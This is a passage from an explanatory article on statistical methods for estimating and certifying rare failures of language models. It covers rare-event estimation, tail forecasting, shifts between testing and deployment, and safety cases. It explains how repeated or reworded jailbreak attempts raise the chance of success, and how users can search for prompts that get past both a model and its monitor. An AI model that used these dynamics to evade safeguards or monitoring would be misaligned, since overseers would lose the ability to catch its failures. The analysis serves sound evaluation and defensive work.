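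Miller advises against removing W by setting the temperature to zero, because the model then gives one fixed answer to each question. In the same example, every chance above 50% becomes certain success and every chance below 50% becomes certain failure. V rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no lower than before, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it. Lowering the temperature can also hide failures. If the model's first token decides whether it complies, and it complies 30% of the time at temperature 1, it refuses every time at temperature zero.

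Miller calculates 95% intervals with the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed that this works poorly for small tests. If a test finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model were certain never to fail. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson method, and describe the Clopper-Pearson method as reliable but wider than necessary.

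A bound can also be far too cautious. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems for regulators with Hoeffding's inequality, and acknowledges that it may greatly overestimate the failure rate. After n clean tests, the 95% limit from this inequality is

√(ln 20/(2n))

For 1,000 tests this is 3.9%, or 13 times the limit from the rule of three. Reaching 0.3% would take about 166,000 clean tests.

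Official guidance has begun to cover these questions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, which recommends explicit statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate the difficulty of each question. It also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. A safety claim about untested prompts needs the second kind of accuracy, which has wider error bars. A separate NIST draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, sets out preliminary, voluntary practices.

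### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Some researchers write the distribution of prompts as a computer program, which makes clear what a claim covers and lets anyone draw new samples. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, LLMCert-B, previously called QuaCer-B. It starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The program draws a random prefix, adds it to every prompt in the set, and checks whether the responses treat the groups differently. Each set counts as one trial, so the related prompts don't inflate the sample size.

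The Clopper-Pearson method then gives limits on the probability of an unbiased result, even if the model is a black box. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that a context of about 2,000 tokens allows around 10^10,000 different prompts, but the calculation doesn't use this number, and neither does the rule of three.

Later certificates cover more realistic variation. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, generate questions from databases of linked facts and add synonyms and distracting text, so the certified probability accounts for these changes in wording. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, treat a whole conversation as one trial. They sample sequences of related harmful questions and certify a lower limit on the probability of a catastrophic response. This limit reached 70% for the worst model.

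*Lumos*, by Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), is a programming language for writing such distributions. In one example, Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. Lower limits like this are strong evidence of danger because they show that the model fails often under conditions anyone can reproduce.

Upper limits are easier to misread. A certificate of this kind describes an average over the distribution, whereas randomized smoothing covers every prompt within a stated distance. One of LLMCert-B's distributions consists of random token strings, so it includes every possible jailbreak of the chosen length. But with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the chance of drawing one particular 20-token string is about 1 in 10^103, so the certificate could be almost perfect even if that string jailbroke the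 model every time.

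## From tests to deployment: rare failures, changed conditions and chosen inputs

A model with a low measured failure rate can still cause serious harm after release. It may handle so many requests that even rare failures happen often, its users and settings may change, and some users will look for prompts that make it fail. These problems can all arise without chaos, though prompt sensitivity makes some of them worse.

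### Rare failures on a large scale

A failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Models with similarly high benchmark scores can have very different failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts reliabilities of 99.9% and 99.999%. In a billion uses, a model with 99.9% reliability would fail a million times, and one with 99.999% reliability would fail 10,000 times.

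Some failures are rare because the model seldom samples a harmful reply, even to a harmful request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, sampling 10,000 replies to each request from each model. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

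Errors by the judge could inflate these figures. If it mislabelled one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. But Olmo's total was lower than that, so false alarms can't explain most of Llama's total unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's replies.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. Testers measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the highest values.

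They start with the elicitation probability p of each prompt, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from about −2.6 at one in a million to 0.4 at 50%. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for a common class of distributions the logarithm of this share follows a nearly straight line among the highest scores:

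ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, and Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The largest score among n prompts should lie near the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the highest elicitation probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. Evaluators can therefore forecast a dangerous prompt even if no test prompt has produced a failure.

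Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

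These tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is much smaller than the probability of a harmful reply of any kind. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a key word. The forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average, and in three quarters of cases they were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

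They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all n prompts:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 prompts independently has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

None of the experiments extrapolated more than about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would be a millionfold extrapolation, and a line that fits well over the shorter range may not continue that far.

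### When the test lacks a kind of prompt

The forecast did worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to user prompts marked as toxic, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, by a factor of about 60.

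A likely reason is that real prompts include more distinct kinds than those in the earlier study, where a language model generated all the requests about a substance from one instruction. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger that makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including it, whereas a billion uses would include it about 10,000 times. When the test misses the trigger, its highest scores come only from prompts without it. If those scores carry no information about prompts with the trigger, a better forecasting formula can't help.

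Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the formula. They took a small model that had to keep a password secret and trained it so that a forecast from a few prompts matched its behaviour on many more. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Without a safeguard, however, the model could become more predictable by becoming worse at keeping the secret. In one run, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs examples of the rare attacks during training, so it can't prepare a model for a trigger that nobody has thought of.

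### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Researchers have also tried to measure very small failure rates directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They used models with one to four layers and inputs of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would miss most of the rare outputs.

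Importance sampling makes the rare output more common and then corrects for having done so. If P(x) is the normal probability of an input and Q(x) its probability in the altered sample, the estimate is the average of

P(x)/Q(x) if x produces the target token, and 0 otherwise

An input that appears 1,000 times as often as normal has a thousandth of the normal weight. To choose Q, the distribution that inputs are sampled from, the software searches for inputs that raise the target token's logit.

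Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without needing examples of it. The software records the model's internal vectors on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial vectors that would produce the target token. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

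*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searches for the rarest tokens often find nothing and return an estimate of zero. Recombining vectors avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. The paper's own method approaches the rare output in stages, just as a one-in-100-million chance can be split into eight successive one-in-ten chances. This method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety assessment, recombination could do better because its errors were on the cautious side.

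A trigger unlike anything in the sample can defeat both importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find the trigger, which may be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled value designed to be impossible to reverse in practice. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues more generally that the space of inputs is too large to search thoroughly, and favours methods that don't depend on finding bad inputs. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find them, but it assumes that the model's rare internal states are new combinations of common ones. If a trigger switches on a mechanism that ordinary inputs never use,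 the recombined vectors won't reveal it.

Estimates for a single prompt have a similar weakness. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies by sampling from a version of the model that they had pushed towards harmful behaviour, then correcting for the change. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post about a related method, described how that method could go wrong. If the altered model's only insult is "numbskull", the method will miss the rare cases where the original model says "buffoon".

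Random sampling works as well on a jagged model as on a smooth one, so chaos isn't what makes rare failures hard to measure. Jaggedness does hinder a search, because a search follows near misses towards a failure, and a function as jagged as a hash has none.

### Changed conditions

A failure rate belongs to a model in a particular setting. If prompts of kind k make up a share w(k) of all use and fail at a rate f(k), the overall rate is

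p = Σ w(k)·f(k)

New users can change the mix of prompts, and with it the overall failure rate. Suppose 99.9% of test prompts are routine and fail 0.01% of the time, while the other 0.1% are difficult and fail 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.02%. If difficult prompts grow to 5% of use, that rate rises to 0.51%, even though the model is the same.

A new system prompt, tool or model version can change the failure rates themselves. Cartagena and Teixeira, for example, found large differences between system prompts. A new tool can also create failures that earlier tests could not have shown, since a model can't email a confidential file to the wrong person until it has access to email.

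Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave similar warnings about conventional software. Test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, and engineers could not use reliability measured in one environment to calculate reliability in another. Repairs are also risky, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure.

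Old test results can still be used if only the mix of prompts changes. Testers who have measured f(k) for every kind of prompt can recalculate the overall failure rate using each kind's new share. Otherwise, if no prompt is more than r times as common in deployment as in the test, they can conclude that the failure rate is at most r times as high, so an upper limit of 0.3% becomes 3% for r = 10. Showing that the two sets of prompts are similar on average isn't enough. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be extremely close by two standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

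When the model or its software changes, the best evidence that the old tests still apply is a guarantee that the new version produces the same numbers to the last bit. Without that guarantee, developers can run the old and new versions on the same prompts. The new failure rate is at most the old one plus the share of prompts on which only the new version fails. But if 1,000 prompts reveal no such case, that share could still be 0.3%, which is no better than the limit from testing the new version on its own. So if developers needed a million tests to establish a very low failure rate, a quick comparison can't show that the new version's rate is just as low.

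A new system prompt or tool is a large change that would alter the failure rate of even a perfectly smooth model, so chaos isn't the cause here either. Because of prompt sensitivity, developers can't assume that a minor edit to the system prompt is harmless. The average effect of such edits may be small, though, as Järviniemi and colleagues found for irrelevant details in their scenarios.

### Chosen inputs

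A user who wants a harmful reply can keep trying and use the one attempt that works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, 1,000 tries succeed with probability 0.63. Studies find that success rises with the number of superficially varied attempts.

The formula overstates the risk if some requests are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose 1% of requests have a 10% chance of success on each try and the rest never succeed. The average chance is still 0.001, but 1,000 tries at one randomly chosen request succeed only about 1% of the time. A user who would accept a harmful reply to any of the requests can try a different one each time, which brings the chance back to 63%.

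Prompt sensitivity matters most here, because rewording a request helps only if some wordings work better than others. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to create attacks. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. The smallest estimates are rough, since 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check them.

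A hypothetical example shows how much a user can gain by choosing among wordings. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the success probability is normally distributed across wordings, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 25 wordings would then typically be about 90 times as likely to succeed as the median wording, and the best of 1,000 about 1,700 times, as long as the probabilities stay well below 100%. A test that reports the average over randomly sampled wordings gives little information about the best one.

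Scatter around a decision boundary is enough to cause this variation without chaos. Chaos could even make systematic attacks harder. An attacker who can tell that one attempt came closer than another can build on the closer one, but only if similar prompts tend to get similar replies. If nobody could predict the effect of a change in wording, attackers would have to try wordings at random.

Certificates from randomized smoothing cover chosen prompts as well as random ones, but only within a few tokens of a given prompt. Limiting the number of tries works for any wording. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a user limited to ten tries has a 1% chance of success, but someone with 100 accounts gets 1,000 tries and a 63% chance.

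### An older argument about software testing

Engineers had to assess very low failure rates long before language models existed. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, about 1.1 million years with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

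Littlewood and Strigini asked what engineers can conclude from a test without failures. If they know nothing else about the program, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a given time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. Engineers would therefore have to run it for a billion hours without failure before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

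They also explained why tougher tests can't shorten the wait. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one. But software failures come from particular combinations of events, and success on one input doesn't guarantee success on a similar one. Language models share this problem with ordinary programs, where the explanation didn't involve chaos.

The argument has exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the necessary testing would take only 16 days. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

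In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their work. They wrote that cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, and that the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the method for deciding which results were correct.

That reply applies well to language models. If each test takes ten seconds and a developer runs 1,000 at a time, 3 million tests take about eight hours. It is much harder to find 3 million independent prompts that represent real use, and a judge that can reliably grade the outputs.

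### What safety cases add to test results

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and it can combine test results with other protections. Schwarzer and Niekum cite two examples from AI research. *Safety cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes arguments that a model cannot cause a catastrophe and arguments that control measures would prevent one. Prompt sensitivity affects the evidence for inability, because a model that fails a dangerous task with one wording may succeed with another, so testers have to look for its best performance instead of its average. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that training can make an AI research agent mostly honest, and relies on using the agent where some errors are tolerable.

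Monitoring gives developers a second chance to stop a failure. The rate of failures that get through is

P(failure) × P(monitor misses it, given a failure)

If the model fails in 0.3% of uses and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, 0.003% of uses cause harm. Testers have to measure the monitor's miss rate on the model's own failures, because a prompt that makes the model fail may also make the monitor miss the failure. Butler and Finelli discuss this problem in systems that compare several separately written versions of a program. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Users can make the problem worse by searching for prompts that get past both the model and the monitor.

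Monitoring can also be used to predict failures before they happen. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment and using them to forecast how long deployment can continue at low risk. These forecasts would be based on real prompts, so differences between testing and use would affect them less.

Limiting the consequences of failures can work even if nobody knows the failure rate. If ordinary software stops an agent from spending more than $100 per task, failures on 1,000 tasks can't cost more than $100,000, however the model responds to its prompts. Some harms can't be limited this way. A developer can't take back dangerous instructions once a user has read them, and Wu and Hilton discuss behaviour so catastrophic that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

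Staged release starts with a small number of uses and expands if nothing goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggest that some systems could face less stringent requirements at the beginning of their operational life, as an open decision about acceptable risk. Their formula for failure-free runs gives a rough idea of how quickly a release can grow:

| Size of the next stage | Chance that it has no failures |
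|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean uses so far | 91% |
| Equal to the clean uses so far | 50% |
| Ten times the clean uses so far | 9% |
| 1,000 times the clean uses so far | 0.1% |

Releasing a model in stages lets the developer stop before most of the failures happen. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a stage of 1,000 uses causes about one failure, while an immediate release to a million uses causes about 1,000. Staging doesn't make the release more likely to finish without a failure. After 1,000 clean uses, the chance of reaching about a million without one is 0.1%, whether the total doubles ten times or grows in a single step. To stop early, the developer also has to notice failures quickly, and early stages are informative only if early users resemble later ones. For example, an attacker who waits for the full release will not appear in the earlier results.
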